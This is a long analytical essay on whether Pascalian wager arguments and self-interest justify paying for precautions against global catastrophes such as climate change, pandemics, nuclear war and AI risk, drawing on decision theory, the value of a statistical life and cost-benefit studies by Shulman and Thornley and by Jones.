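The first half of Haller's book argues that predictions of global catastrophe are uncertain. The second half argues that precaution will nevertheless "maximize expected utilities", which means that it has the highest expected value for those who choose it, and it ends with a chapter called "A Pascalian Argument for Precaution". The payoffs are:

| | The threat is real | The threat is not real |
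|---|---|---|
| Take precautions | Catastrophe averted, at a high cost | The cost is wasted |
| Carry on as before | Catastrophe | Nothing lost |

To get from this table to a conclusion about self-interest, the argument needs roughly these premises:

| Premise | Model for it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Science shows that catastrophe is possible, but not whether it is likely | Haller's account of global models | For some threats, scientists can estimate the chance |
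| The choice is live, forced and momentous | James | The threat may be dead to the person addressed |
| When evidence can't settle such a choice, the stakes may | James and Pascal | Evidence may settle part of it |
| The chooser would lose far more in the catastrophe than precautions cost | Pascal | The chooser may be dead by then |
| Precautions work, and bring no comparable danger of their own | Pascal's table assumes the same about belief | Precautions might cause a catastrophe |

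The doubt about the first premise does little to weaken the case for precaution. If the chance of climate catastrophe is at least 10%, as Wagner and Weitzman estimated, we have a better reason to act than a wager argument could provide.

Let *p* be the chance that the threat is real, *L* the loss if it strikes, and *C* the cost of a precaution that works. Someone who takes the precaution loses *C* whatever happens, while someone who doesn't has an expected loss of *p* × *L*. Taking the precaution is therefore better whenever *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is a million times the cost, a chance of one in 500,000 is enough to justify the precaution. If the loss is infinite, any chance above zero is enough.

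The wager argument can work even if the citizen distrusts the models. She only has to give the disaster some chance, and she does so unless she is certain that the models are wrong. Distrust doesn't justify that certainty, because an unreliable model could as easily underestimate a danger as exaggerate it.

This wager is better than Pascal's in two ways. First, a country can build defences without believing that the disaster will come, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Pascal's wager requires belief, and James pointed out that nobody can simply decide to believe something, which is why Pascal had to recommend holy water and masses in the hope that belief would follow. Second, cutting emissions has the same effect on an ice sheet whatever people's motives are, whereas James suspected that God would take pleasure in refusing heaven to anyone who believed for the sake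 of the reward.

### Precautions that cause catastrophes

Pascal's table includes only one God. Critics reply that there might be others, and Turner and Hartzell describe one who rewards people for following the evidence and severely punishes those who believe in order to avoid future harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* mentions an even more awkward case, a "perverse master" who punishes exactly the people who bet on him. If such gods are possible, betting on God could lead to the outcome the bettor wanted to avoid.

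Manson copies this many-gods objection when he argues against guarding against every barely possible catastrophe, since the precaution might possibly cause one too. In *Formulating the Precautionary Principle* (2002), he called the rule that demands such precautions the catastrophe principle. Deep cuts in emissions, for example, could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring to power militarist governments that start a nuclear war. The rule then requires us both to cut emissions and not to cut them. *Pascal and decision theory* (2003) gives a similar example, in which lower use of fossil fuel leads to economic collapse, nuclear war and a nuclear winter that kills everyone.

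Requiring that the precaution itself be safe doesn't help. If the mere possibility of catastrophe counts against burning coal, it must also count against every substitute, because nobody can rule out every way a policy might lead to catastrophe.

A better reply is to require more than bare possibility. One version of the precautionary principle that Boyer-Kassem quotes applies only if there is a "scientifically plausible mechanism" by which the activity can lead to catastrophe. Shue similarly requires a well-understood mechanism, and Haller too speaks of plausible possibilities. Such a requirement rules out perverse gods and most invented stories. It also requires the citizen to trust some of the science. She needn't accept any forecast of how hot the world will be in 2100, but she must accept that carbon dioxide traps heat. That is reasonable to ask, although it makes the argument less independent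 of the models than it first appears.

The story about depression and war also has a mechanism, which is a problem for Haller. A depression did help to bring the Nazis to power in the 1930s, and a world war followed. How seriously to take the story depends on what the precaution costs. A programme that costs $5,000 a head over ten years is very unlikely to ruin an economy. At $500,000 a head it would take half of national output, about twice the share that the United States lost between 1929 and 1933. The comparison is loose, because the programme would employ people and a depression puts them out of work. Still, Manson's objection is weak against cheap precautions and gets stronger as the cost rises, so it is strongest against the claim that precaution is worthwhile at any price.

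### Infinite losses

The wager seemed to need no estimate of probability because an infinite loss multiplied by any nonzero chance is infinite. The philosopher Alan Hájek used the same reasoning against Pascal. A man who ignores the wager and goes out for a hamburger still has some chance of becoming a believer later. That chance multiplied by an infinite reward is also infinite, so going out for a hamburger has the same expected value as going to mass.

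Infinite losses cause the same trouble, since a 1% chance of one counts the same as a 2% chance. A programme that removed the original threat completely would still carry some chance, however slight, of a war like the one in Manson's story, so it would count as no better. The argument therefore gives no reason to choose one option over another.

*Surreal Decisions* (2021) fixes the arithmetic with surreal numbers, in which 1% of an infinite quantity is less than 2% of it. This answers Hájek, but not the many-gods objection, because the right bet still depends on how probable the bettor thinks each god is. *Surreal Decisions* concludes that the wager can't supply a reason for belief that is independent of the evidence. The fix is also unwelcome for the programme, because it makes any cut in the chance of an infinite loss worth more than any finite sacrifice. That brings back strict priority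 and its ruinous spending on tiny reductions in risk.

*Exceeding Expectations* (2018) proposes a different rule, stochastic dominance. Under this rule, we should choose an option over the alternative if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of outcome, and more likely to reach some level. In the paper's example of an angry god, one bet carries a 9% chance of infinite loss and a 1% chance of infinite gain, while the other reverses these probabilities. In the remaining 90% of cases, the bets have the same outcome. The expected value of both bets is undefined, but the second is obviously better, and the rule selects it.

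The rule is less helpful when safety costs money. The programme raises the country's chance of escaping the disaster from 98% to 99%, but leaves it no chance of escaping with all its money. If nothing else is uncertain, neither option dominates the other, so the rule permits both.

It is better to deny that the loss is infinite. Even human extinction would end a finite number of lives and prevent a finite number of others, if humanity would have died out eventually anyway. If the loss is finite, the dangers on each side can offset each other. Suppose the programme cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1% but has a 0.3% chance of setting off an equally bad war. The net reduction is 0.7 percentage points, worth $35,000 a head on the scale used before, instead of $50,000. The country should still pay $5,000 but no longer $50,000. If the chance of war were 1%, the programme would be worth nothing.

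This fixes the reasoning, but someone has to estimate the probabilities. The estimates needn't be exact. It may be enough to know that burning coal is much more dangerous than burning less of it.

### The dismal theorem

Economists had a similar argument about climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman reviewed 22 studies and found a small chance of warming by ten or even twenty degrees. Under the assumptions of his "dismal theorem", the expected loss from such a threat has no upper limit, even though every possible loss is finite.

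An old gambling puzzle, the St. Petersburg game, helps explain this. In the version in *Exceeding Expectations*, a ticket pays $2 with a probability of one half, $4 with a probability of one quarter, $8 with a probability of one eighth, and so on without end. Every prize is finite, but each adds $1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. If the probabilities were instead one quarter, one sixteenth, one sixty-fourth and so on, the prizes would add 50 cents, 25 cents, 12.5 cents and so on, and the total would be only $1. Whether the total is finite depends on how fast the probabilities shrink compared with how fast the prizes grow. Statisticians say that a distribution has a fat tail when the probabilities of extreme outcomes shrink slowly.

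Weitzman thought that ignorance itself raises the probability we should assign to extreme outcomes. *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, one of his working papers, considers an unknown number that scales up every shock to the system. We can learn about this number only from experience, and when experience doesn't narrow it down enough, we have to give extreme damage more weight than we would if we knew the number. The paper's theorem also assumes that people's welfare falls without limit as their income approaches zero. Together, the two assumptions imply that people should be willing to give up almost everything now to secure a little income in the worst futures.

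On Weitzman's account, the less we know about how bad things could get, the more we should be willing to pay for protection. If so, the weakness of the models, which Haller's distrustful citizen took as a reason to relax, is a reason for her to pay more.

William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that a catastrophe on this scale would require an improbably sensitive climate, improbably high damage, and improbably complacent governments together, even as the warning signs accumulated. In *The Economics of Tail Events* (2011) he added that anyone who accepted the theorem would "drown in a sea of anxiety", because many dangers besides climate change have frightening tails. The same reasoning might even justify wars to prevent distant and barely visible threats.

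Nordhaus's point about several conditions is good, but it doesn't show that the danger is negligible. If the three conditions were independent and each had a one in ten chance of holding, the chance of all three holding would be one in a thousand. People insure their houses against smaller chances. The conditions also may not be independent, since a very sensitive climate would tend to do more damage. His point about anxiety is stronger. If every threat with a fat tail justifies unlimited spending, we can't use the theorem to choose which threats to spend on, which is Manson's difficulty again.

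Weitzman did not claim that losses were infinite. When he put a limit on how bad the worst outcome could be, the answer depended heavily on that limit, and nobody knows what it should be. His more modest conclusion, that unlikely extreme outcomes may matter more to the decision than likely moderate ones, holds despite Nordhaus's criticism, and like the repaired wager it depends on evidence about probabilities.

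### Two advisers

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman asked what a policymaker should do if she found his alarming estimate and another economist's calmer one equally credible. He compared the policymaker to a homeowner whose two advisers disagree about fire insurance, and asked whether she should choose between them by tossing a coin.

Suppose a fire would cost the homeowner $500,000 and full insurance costs $200 a year. One adviser estimates the yearly chance of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and the other at 1 in 1,000.

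| | Chance of a fire | Expected loss | Advice at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm adviser | 1 in 10,000 | $50 | Don't insure |
| Worried adviser | 1 in 1,000 | $500 | Insure |
| Equal trust in both | 5.5 in 10,000 | $275 | Insure |

She should insure, and a coin toss would give her the wrong answer half the time. She trusts both advisers equally, but the worried one counts for more in her decision because ignoring a correct warning would cost her much more than buying a needless policy. She should insure as long as she gives the worried adviser more than a third of her trust.

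A homeowner who thinks the chance of a fire could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 has to average the two probabilities. If she averages 1,000 and 10,000 instead, she will conclude that the chance is 1 in 5,500, put her expected loss at $91, and mistakenly refuse the policy. The opposite mistake is to insure at any premium because a fire would be so terrible. At $300 a year, the expected loss no longer justifies the policy, although a cautious person might still buy it.

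This is probably the most persuasive form of Haller's argument, because the citizen doesn't have to believe the models, just as the homeowner doesn't have to believe the worried adviser. But the homeowner has two numbers, and if the worried adviser had said only that a fire was possible, the homeowner couldn't tell whether the insurance was worth $200. Insurance also pays her after a fire, whereas the programme only makes the disaster less likely. The citizen therefore gains from it only if it protects her while she is alive.

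### Who collects on the bet

Pascal's bettor risks her own pleasures for a chance at eternal life for herself. James also defended a person's right to take a risk when, in his words, "my own stake is important enough". It is less clear that someone who makes sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe is betting for her own benefit.

One difficulty is that a selfish person has much less at stake. The loss of humanity is so vast mainly because of all the people who would die or never live, and caring about them for their own sake is a moral reason. The selfish citizen stands to lose her own life, and people accept small risks to their lives every day. If she values her life at $10 million, a figure in line with the value of a statistical life, a payment of $5,000 makes sense for her only if it cuts her chance of dying by at least 1 in 2,000. For $50,000 the figure is 1 in 200, and for $500,000 it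 is 1 in 20. So the rule that any chance is enough fails for the selfish person, whom the wager was meant to persuade.

She may also die before the disaster comes. Suppose she has twenty years to live, the disaster is equally likely to happen at any time in the next hundred years, and the payment would remove all the danger to her. Only a fifth of the danger then falls within her lifetime, so paying $5,000 would be in her interest only if her chance of being killed, assuming she lived through the century, were at least 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 2,000. If the disaster can't happen for fifty years, she has no selfish reason to pay.

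Pascal's bettor also doesn't need anyone else's help, whereas a citizen who pays her $5,000 towards the programme gains almost no safety if everyone else keeps theirs. James noticed that a few robbers can hold up a whole train because each passenger expects to be shot if he resists alone, and he thought the passengers would all rise if they trusted one another. Trust isn't enough for the programme, because a citizen who is sure that everyone else will pay is better off keeping her money.

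A defender can reply that few people care only about themselves. If a grandmother wants her grandchildren to live in safety, then on many accounts of what is good for a person, their safety is part of her own interest, even after she dies. This reply works for many people, but if everything a person cares about counts as her interest, so does the welfare of any strangers she cares about, and the prudential argument then differs little from the moral one. The reply also gives no reason to act to someone who cares about neither grandchildren nor strangers.

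The bet could instead be collective. Haller concludes that "we" should not risk catastrophe, and a nation will probably last longer than twenty years. A government can also tax everyone, so no citizen has to wonder whether the others will pay. But the argument then rests on the nation's self-interest, and an elderly citizen can still ask why she should put the nation's interests before her own. Any answer will appeal either to a duty to her compatriots or to a benefit she will live to receive.

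The wager therefore appeals most to self-interest when the danger is close and the precaution is cheap. Ozone depletion is the best fit among Haller's examples, because a thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which can cause skin cancer in people already alive. The slow melting of an ice sheet fits worst, since nobody who pays to prevent it now will live to see most of the flooding.

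## Calculating what self-interest alone would pay

A selfish citizen has little reason to act on the mere possibility of disaster. She needs to know how likely it is, how much of the danger a programme would remove, and what the extra safety is worth to her. Economists have a standard way to price small improvements in safety, so they can calculate what she should be willing to pay if they have estimates of the danger and of how much the programme would reduce it.

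### What the value of a statistical life measures

The method uses the value of a statistical life, which is the average amount people would pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. The result is a rate, like a price per gram. Someone who buys saffron by the gram might never buy a kilo, and likewise the rate doesn't measure what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction". The EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation* explains that the usual name sounds like a demand for your money or your life.

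According to Shulman and Thornley, US agencies rely mainly on wages to value a statistical life, and European agencies on surveys. If a job that carries an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it are valuing a statistical life at $10 million. This method assumes that they know the risk and could have taken the safe job. Surveys avoid that assumption, but Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022) report in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk* that in many of them, the amount people offer for a cut in risk depends too little on its size. For example, if people offer $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000 but only $200 for a cut ten times as large, the first answer implies $10 million per life and the second $2 million.

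The figure also depends on what people can afford. The US Department of Transportation raised its estimate from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025 only because prices and real incomes rose. Poor people would pay less for the same protection, although they want to live just as much. The figure is therefore a bad measure of how much people matter, though it is a reasonable measure of what they would pay out of self-interest.

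A policy that benefits people on average can also leave some of them worse off. It passes a cost-benefit test if its total benefits exceed its total costs, and the EPA acknowledges that some individuals will usually lose. The winners could in principle compensate them, but the test doesn't require it. So a programme can be in a nation's interest without being in the interest of every citizen.

### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

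Shulman and Thornley applied this method to a package of American precautions against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. The package includes vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause pandemics, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, nuclear inspections, and research on AI safety. The items they priced total $319.6 billion over ten years, so they put the cost at less than $400 billion.

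They assume that the package would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so they give each American at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | About 0.055 percentage points |
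| American lives saved in expectation | 0.055% of 330 million | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million a life | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.97 | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans now alive | About 80% of $646 billion | $517 billion |

Most of these choices are cautious. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, $7 million was the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range. The calculation also counts the whole cost at the start of the decade and the benefit only at the end, when discounting at 7% has roughly halved it. The 80% is the share of life-years saved that would go to people alive in 2025. Even if we ignore everyone born later, the package is worth more than it costs.

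Their less cautious variant uses a cut of 0.5 percentage points, which they consider the better estimate, values a life at $11.8 million and discounts at 3%. The benefits are then $8.05 trillion, over 20 times the cost. Discounting matters less than it may seem. *Circular A-4* (2025) describes federal guidance, since withdrawn, that lowered the central rate to 2%. At that rate, the cautious calculation would give about $1.04 trillion instead of $646 billion.

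The result depends much more on the 0.1-percentage-point cut in risk. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a great many worlds that differ from ours only in the things we are unsure about, and they judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it. The package breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points, or 0.08 if only living Americans count, so the cautious version leaves little room for error.

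The package also passes only narrowly if we value lives as health economists often do. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley calculate a benefit of $412 billion. At the older and widely cited $50,000, the benefit would halve and the package as a whole would fail. They reply that the $50,000 threshold has no principled basis, and that many items in the package would pass anyway.

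The evidence for the pandemic measures is better. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that severe have occurred about once a century, a risk of about 1% a year. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures cost. Because this argument relies on past pandemics, a selfish taxpayer who distrusts all forecasts of unprecedented disasters could accept it.

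### The risk figures and newer estimates

Shulman and Thornley took their risk figures from Toby Ord, who estimated a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these threats are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% in a decade at a constant rate. An American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is then about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

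Other forecasters disagree with Ord and with each other. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that in a 2022 tournament, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 20%, and the chance of human extinction by then at 6%. Among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, the medians were 9% and 1%. For each group, the chance of 5 billion deaths should lie between the extinction and catastrophe figures. If the risk is constant over time, that is 0.8% to 2.8% a decade for the experts and 0.1% to 1.2% for the superforecasters. Shulman and Thornley's 1.85% is within the experts' range but above the superforecasters'.

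We can't yet tell which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, but those results can't show which group is right about the end of the century.

More recent estimates depend on how fast AI advances. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and at 5% and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. In the second case, the median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was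 15%.

If the danger is only a tenth of what Shulman and Thornley assume, and the package removes the same proportion of it, the cautious benefit falls from $646 billion to $65 billion, and the country should refuse the package. At that lower level of danger, the benefit in their less cautious variant falls to $805 billion, still twice the cost. Someone who shares the superforecasters' view of the danger therefore needs a more hopeful view of the remedy to justify the package.

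### Jones's selfish agent

The economist Charles Jones asked how much to spend instead of whether one package is worth its price. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person who cares only about her own life. She has an income *y*, which she divides between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(*x*), or the danger passes for good. She chooses *x* to maximise

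u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*,

where u(*c*) is the satisfaction she gets from consuming, *V* is the value to her of the rest of her life, and β is a discount for having to wait for it. At the best choice,

u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*.

The left side is the satisfaction she loses by giving up one more dollar of consumption. The right side is what she gains from the extra safety the dollar buys. She should keep spending until the two sides are equal.

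Jones rearranges this into a formula for *s*, the share of income that goes to safety:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness of spending × remaining risk × value of life.

Effectiveness means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and Jones suggests 0.01 as a low figure. He sets the risk at 1%. The value of life is $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption at $56,000 a year. Multiplying effectiveness (0.01) by the risk (0.01) by the value of life (180) gives 1.8%.

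The same calculation can be done in dollars. Raising spending by 1% would reduce a 1% risk by a ten-thousandth of its size, or one in a million. If her life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10 to her. She should therefore increase her spending until another 1% costs $10, which happens at a total of $1,000, or 1.8% of a year's consumption.

In Jones's fuller model, spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove a quarter of it, leaving 0.75%. On these assumptions, he found that the agent should spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He then ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including an initial risk between 0 and 2% and a value of life between $5 million and $15 million. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of output a year and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs.

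In 33% of the runs, the right amount to spend was zero. This happens when the danger is very small, when little of it can be removed, or when spending removes hardly any of it. If even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, a selfish person should spend nothing, however terrible the disaster would be. Anyone who thinks precaution is worthwhile at any cost must deny this.

### A problem with the baseline

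The 15.8% looks wrong when converted to dollars. Paying that share of income every year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 at Jones's figure of $56,000 a year. That spending lowers the agent's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million a life, so a selfish person wouldn't pay $88,000 for it.

The cause appears to be that Jones counts ten years of spending when he calculates how much protection the agent gets, but only one year when he calculates what it costs her. His test for when to spend nothing has the same problem. By his figures, the agent would give 60% of a year's income to remove all the removable risk, and spending a full year's income removes half of it. So a year's income buys safety worth 30% of a year's income. Jones multiplies this by the ten years of the period, gets 3, and concludes that spending is well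 worth it.

If we count ten years on both sides, the right amount in the baseline is zero, because even the first dollar buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety. The rough estimate of 1.8% is correct for a single year's payment, but over ten years it becomes about 0.18%, or $100, a year. The average across the simulations would also fall.

A selfish person who thinks the risk is high enough could still justify spending a very large amount on AI safety. With a 5% risk and the baseline's other assumptions, the corrected model gives spending of 8.3% of output a year, the same figure Jones reports for a risk of 0.5%. He cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

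The effectiveness of the spending matters just as much. Shulman and Thornley think that about $1,200 per person would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, whereas in Jones's baseline a year's output, about $85,000 per person, cuts it by 0.25 percentage points. Their package is therefore roughly 20 to 30 times as effective per dollar. Some difference is unsurprising, because they cover three threats and choose cheap measures first, but nobody has good evidence for either figure.

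Growiec and Prettner (2025) also reach a high figure, using a different method. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they find that even if the probability of doom is estimated at 1%, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid it. But their planner isn't a selfish individual, and they assume the payment guarantees a good outcome, which real safety spending can't do.

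### Other criticisms of Jones

Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, was the paper's discussant at a conference in July 2025. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* (2025), he called it "admirably bold" but questioned most of its inputs.

Jones had compared AI with Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of output when facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Lashkari replied that Covid caused identifiable deaths and that people knew what they were paying for, while both the danger from AI and the remedy are more speculative. He also suggested a comparison with climate change, whose trends are more predictable but on which the United States spends only about 0.6% to 1.2% of output. Jones's figures are therefore far from what governments do, though governments may be spending too little on both AI risk and climate change.

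He also doubted the surveys, because people tend to exaggerate small probabilities and the wording of a question can change their answers. Some critics he quoted think the survey's questions presupposed the doomsayers' perspective. Even if the estimates are right, Jones's model assumes that spending on safety is separable from the development of AI, and it may not be. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how quickly companies build AI, so their drawbacks include any delay in AI's benefits.

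Other criticisms could raise the sum. Lashkari mentioned catastrophes that don't kill anyone, such as mass unemployment or a few people taking all the power, which the value of a statistical life doesn't cover. He also asked about ambiguity aversion, a dislike of choices with unknown probabilities. An agent who planned for the worst probability the evidence allows would often spend more than Jones's agent, provided the spending still worked. And people will learn more about AI as they develop it, whereas Jones's agent makes one decision at the start. Such learning could favour waiting or acting early, depending on whether the lessons arrive before the disaster.

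Both Lashkari and Judith Chevalier, an economist who published a comment on the paper, asked whether human extinction is only as bad as the sum of everyone's deaths. The answer hardly matters to a selfish person, who dies once either way, but it does affect what a nation would pay. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, looked for evidence in spending on asteroid defence. She estimates that spending about $3 billion reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. In a population of 340 million, that saves about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $750,000 each, a tenth of the $7.5 million per life that Jones's method would suggest.

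Americans may care less about extinction than the sum of individual deaths implies, but Chevalier also suggests that the public struggles to judge very small probabilities. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because only 9% of adults in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't work on asteroid defence. Low spending therefore doesn't prove that spending more would be against Americans' interest.

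### From small risks to large ones

All these calculations multiply a rate that comes from small risks. The EPA says its rules typically lower people's yearly risk of death by up to 1 in 1,000, and it intends the rate for cuts in that general range. The rate can't hold for all risks, because at $10 million a life, a person facing certain death would pay $10 million to escape, more money than most people will ever have.

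As people pay more for safety, they have to give up things that matter more to them, so they will pay less for each further reduction in risk. According to the Cato Institute, the economist James Hammitt calculated that a person would pay $990 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year, but $9,210, rather than $9,900, to avoid a risk ten times as large. *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths* (Hall, Jones and Klenow, 2020) finds a stronger effect at higher risks. It estimates that society would give up 28% of a year's consumption to avoid Covid deaths at a mortality rate of 0.44%, and 41% at a rate of 0.81%. If the sacrifice rose in proportion to the mortality rate, the second figure would be about 52%.

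Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation avoids this problem. Their 0.055-percentage-point reduction in risk is about 1 in 1,800 over the whole decade, which is within the EPA's range. Jones's claim that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk is less secure, because that is more than a year's average output per person. His full model accounts for the increasing hardship of giving up more consumption, so the problem affects his rough figure more than the model.

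In the running example, the citizens' risk falls by 0.5 percentage points, and the estimate that this is worth $50,000 to each of them is probably too high. The size of the error depends on how they pay. Hall and colleagues' percentages are shares of a single year's consumption, whereas a household that can spread $50,000 over ten years won't have to make such drastic cuts. With a lower estimate, the citizens would no longer quite break even at a cost of $50,000 each. The correction makes no practical difference at $5,000, and at $500,000 it only strengthens the selfish case for refusing.

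The usual rate may also be too low for catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley note that the EPA and the British Treasury have recommended placing a higher value on preventing deaths from cancer than deaths from accidents, because dying of cancer is more unpleasant. They think the same applies to death in a nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. Their calculation also leaves out smaller disasters that the package would prevent. These points might offset the falling rate for moderate risks, but they couldn't close a tenfold gap.

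### Why a selfish person would pay a tax but not donate

Shulman and Thornley's package costs $1,212 per person when divided among 330 million Americans, and returns $1,958 per person, or about $1,570 if only people now alive count. Provided that everyone pays, anyone who gets the average benefit gains more than they pay.

If one American pays her $1,212 and nobody else does, she funds one part in 330 million of the package. If protection grows in proportion to spending, the benefit to her is worth about a thousandth of a cent, or half that after discounting. Nearly all the value of her payment goes to other people.

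Economists call this the free-rider problem. It arises whenever people benefit from something whether or not they have paid for it. Here is what she gains or loses overall in each case:

| | Everyone else pays | Nobody else pays |
|---|---|---|
| She pays | Gains $746 | Loses $1,212 |
| She keeps her money | Gains $1,958 | Gains nothing |

She is $1,212 better off if she keeps her money, whatever the others do. But the same is true of everyone else, so if they are all selfish, nobody pays and they all miss a gain of $746. A pledge that takes effect only if enough other people sign would protect her from paying alone, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to let the others sign.

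A tax on everyone would stop her from keeping her money while everyone else pays, and she would choose it over no package at all. But she has no selfish reason to donate and almost none to campaign. If her vote had a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the matter, it would be worth less than a hundredth of a cent to her. So even when the calculation shows that a policy is in people's interest, each of them may have little selfish reason to help bring it about.

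Nations face the same problem, but a large country gets enough of the benefit to act alone. Fewer than 4% of the 5 million lives the package is expected to save worldwide would be American, but it would still be worth its $400 billion price to Americans. A country of 5 million equally rich people would gain about $10 billion, so it could never justify buying the package itself and might as well wait for the Americans to buy it. Chevalier finds this pattern in asteroid defence, where the United States and Europe pay for almost everything.

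She expects worse for AI, because developing it is profitable. If rich countries restrain their own companies, other countries can profit by moving ahead, which would undo some of the safety gained. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones describes the same dilemma among AI companies, each of which reasons that slowing down alone won't prevent a disaster, so it may as well keep competing. He suggests taxing the chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research. A government can impose such a tax within its own country, but taxing chips across countries would require an agreement, and each country would have a selfish reason to leave compliance to the others.

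## Cases where duty and self-interest recommend different things

A tax can stop citizens from leaving others to pay for a precaution, and a treaty can sometimes do the same for countries. Neither helps if people would be better off without the precaution even when everyone pays. Duty may still require it, in which case duty and self-interest support opposite policies. This can happen because the harm comes after the payers are dead, because the precaution helps only survivors and their descendants, or because the source of the danger also offers benefits that the payers want.

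### Harm that comes after the payers are dead

Suppose the disaster in the running example can't happen for 150 years, but the programme has to start now. It still costs $5,000 per person and cuts the chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. If the population stays the same size, it saves an expected 500,000 lives at $1 million each. When the danger lay within the next ten years, duty and national self-interest both favoured paying for the programme. Now nobody who pays will live to see the disaster. Some might care about grandchildren born twenty years from now, but even those grandchildren would be 130 by then, so the programme is worth practically nothing to a selfish citizen.

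A nation may last 150 years even though its citizens won't, so the programme could still be in the nation's interest. But economists would discount the benefit. At 2% a year, a benefit of $50,000 per person in 150 years is worth about $2,560 today, and at 7% it is worth about $2. The country would refuse to pay $5,000 at either rate.

The moral argument changes much less. If suffering matters equally whenever it occurs, as Greaves and colleagues hold, the 500,000 lives count in full. The non-identity problem weakens the consent argument over such a long period, but a later date doesn't change Jonas's imperative.

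One can test for this conflict by comparing the price with only the benefits that would arrive within the youngest payer's lifetime. The duty also depends on whether later people could take the precaution themselves. If the programme could start in 140 years, people now alive could leave it to their descendants, perhaps with some money to help, and would be obliged to do much less.

Climate change is the obvious real case, because later generations can't easily undo earlier emissions. A selfish citizen has no reason to pay to save an ice sheet that will outlast her, but she may have a reason to pay for protection against heatwaves and floods in her own lifetime, which cutting emissions also reduces. Suppose a measure costs her $5,000, spares her $3,000 of damage and spares later people $30,000. She has a duty to support it, though doing so is against her self-interest. If it cost her $2,000,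 supporting it would also be in her self-interest. So whether duty and self-interest agree about the climate depends on the measure and on how its benefits are spread over time.

Climate policy also has a separate free-rider problem. Shulman and Thornley give the example of switching from fossil fuels to renewable energy, which is too expensive for any nation to fund in its own interest but worthwhile for a coalition. An agreement between nations can solve that problem, but people who haven't been born can't sign one. A government can still shift more of the cost to the later generations it protects by borrowing money and leaving them to repay it. Shulman and Thornley also point out that extreme climate change could aggravate international conflict and leave humanity more vulnerable to other catastrophes. Those dangers may arrive well before the sea rises, which gives people now alive a larger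 stake than the ice sheet alone would.

### Refuges for rebuilding civilisation

Some precautions would help humanity recover from a catastrophe without preventing it or protecting most people from it. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) considers well-stocked shelters, constantly staffed with people trained to rebuild civilisation after a nuclear war, a pandemic or an asteroid strike. He thinks they would have an unimpressive cost per life saved, but could conceivably have an impressive cost per future generation allowed to exist.

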